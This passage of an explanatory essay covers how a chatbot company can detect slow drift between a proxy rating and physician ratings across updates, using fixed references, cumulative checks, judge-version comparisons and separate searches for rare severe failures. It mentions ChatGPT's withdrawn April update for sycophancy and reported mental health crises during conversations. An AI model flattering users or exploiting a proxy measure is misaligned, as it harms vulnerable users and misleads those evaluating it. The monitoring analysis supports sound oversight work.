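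Suppose each of ten updates widens the proxy–gold gap by 2 points, and the company compares each version with the one before. Each check can reliably detect a 6-point change. A 2-point change will be significant only about 15% of the time, so on average one or two of the ten checks will raise an alarm, and about one series in five will have no alarms. The company may also dismiss a single alarm, because ten checks would produce at least one false alarm 40% of the time even if nothing had changed. Group-sequential tests and cumulative-sum charts are among the methods designed for repeated checks.

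After ten updates, the gap has grown by 20 points. Comparing the latest version with the original, using a check of the same size, would almost certainly reveal it. If the company had made this comparison after every update, it would have had an 80% chance of detecting the drift by the third update, when the gap had grown by 6 points.

Even without new ratings, the company could add up its ten estimates. If each check used new samples, the sum would have a standard error of about 6.8 points, which is small enough to detect a 20-point change in most cases. The company can't calculate this sum if it recorded only "pass" or "fail" after each check.

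Medical researchers call this problem biocreep. If drug B is only slightly worse than drug A, and drug C only slightly worse than drug B, each can pass its trial while patients' treatment gets steadily worse. *Non-adherence in non-inferiority trials* gives an example of four successive drugs that are 10%, 20%, 30% and 40% less effective than the original. *A victim of its own progress*, an article on migraine prevention, recommends basing the acceptable loss partly on the original drug's trials against a placebo. Another remedy is to test all versions in one trial, as in *The DURATIONS randomised trial design*, which compares several lengths of treatment.

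For a chatbot, the company can do this by having physicians re-rate some of the first version's answers in every check. The first version is a reference point but not necessarily a good model, so the company also needs to measure that version's gap. When OpenAI withdrew the April update, for example, it went back to the March version, which also had problems with sycophancy, according to The Decoder.

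The company also has to keep the proxy fixed or know how it has changed. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, Zhang and Yang (2026) had old and new versions of three language models score the same research proposals. One new version was more lenient than its predecessor by about a third of a standard deviation. Another gave 93% of the proposals the same score, which made it almost useless for ranking them.

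Zhang and Yang recommend scoring a fixed set of items with both the old and new versions of a model before switching, which takes about 200 model calls. The result can depend on which items are chosen. For the third model, the new version appeared stricter by 0.30 standard deviations on a specially constructed set but by only 0.11 on a broader sample, where the difference was not significant. A company should therefore include ordinary answers in its fixed set.

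### Whether continual correction is enough

Supporters of continual correction can reply that each retraining of the proxy removes some of the existing gap, so the gaps from successive updates do not simply add up. If each update adds 2 points and each retraining removes half of the total, the gap never exceeds 4 points. The company might reasonably decide that this is too small to justify hiring 40 physicians, especially if the updates also bring real improvements.

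This argument depends on how much of the gap retraining removes. If it removes only 10% each time, the gap will exceed 13 points by the tenth update and eventually approach 20. Retraining also cannot remove errors that the people supplying new labels miss. The company can measure the drift that remains by comparing the current version with the first, so continual correction makes a fixed reference more useful.

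A small average gap can also hide rare but severe failures. If one answer in 1,000 loses 80 points, the average falls by only 0.08 points, which no affordable spot check could detect. A random sample of 400 answers would contain no such failure about two-thirds of the time, and a 95% chance of seeing at least one would require about 3,000 answers. But a failure that affected one in 1,000 of ChatGPT's 500 million weekly users would reach 500,000 people a week.

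The *New York Times* investigation identified nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine were hospitalized and three died, The Decoder reports. Not all of these cases were linked to the April update, and they do not show how often such crises occur or how many the chatbot caused. But an average rating would not reveal this kind of harm. A company should look for such failures separately, by testing high-risk conversations and investigating users' complaints, and should set a limit on them that applies however good the average scores are.
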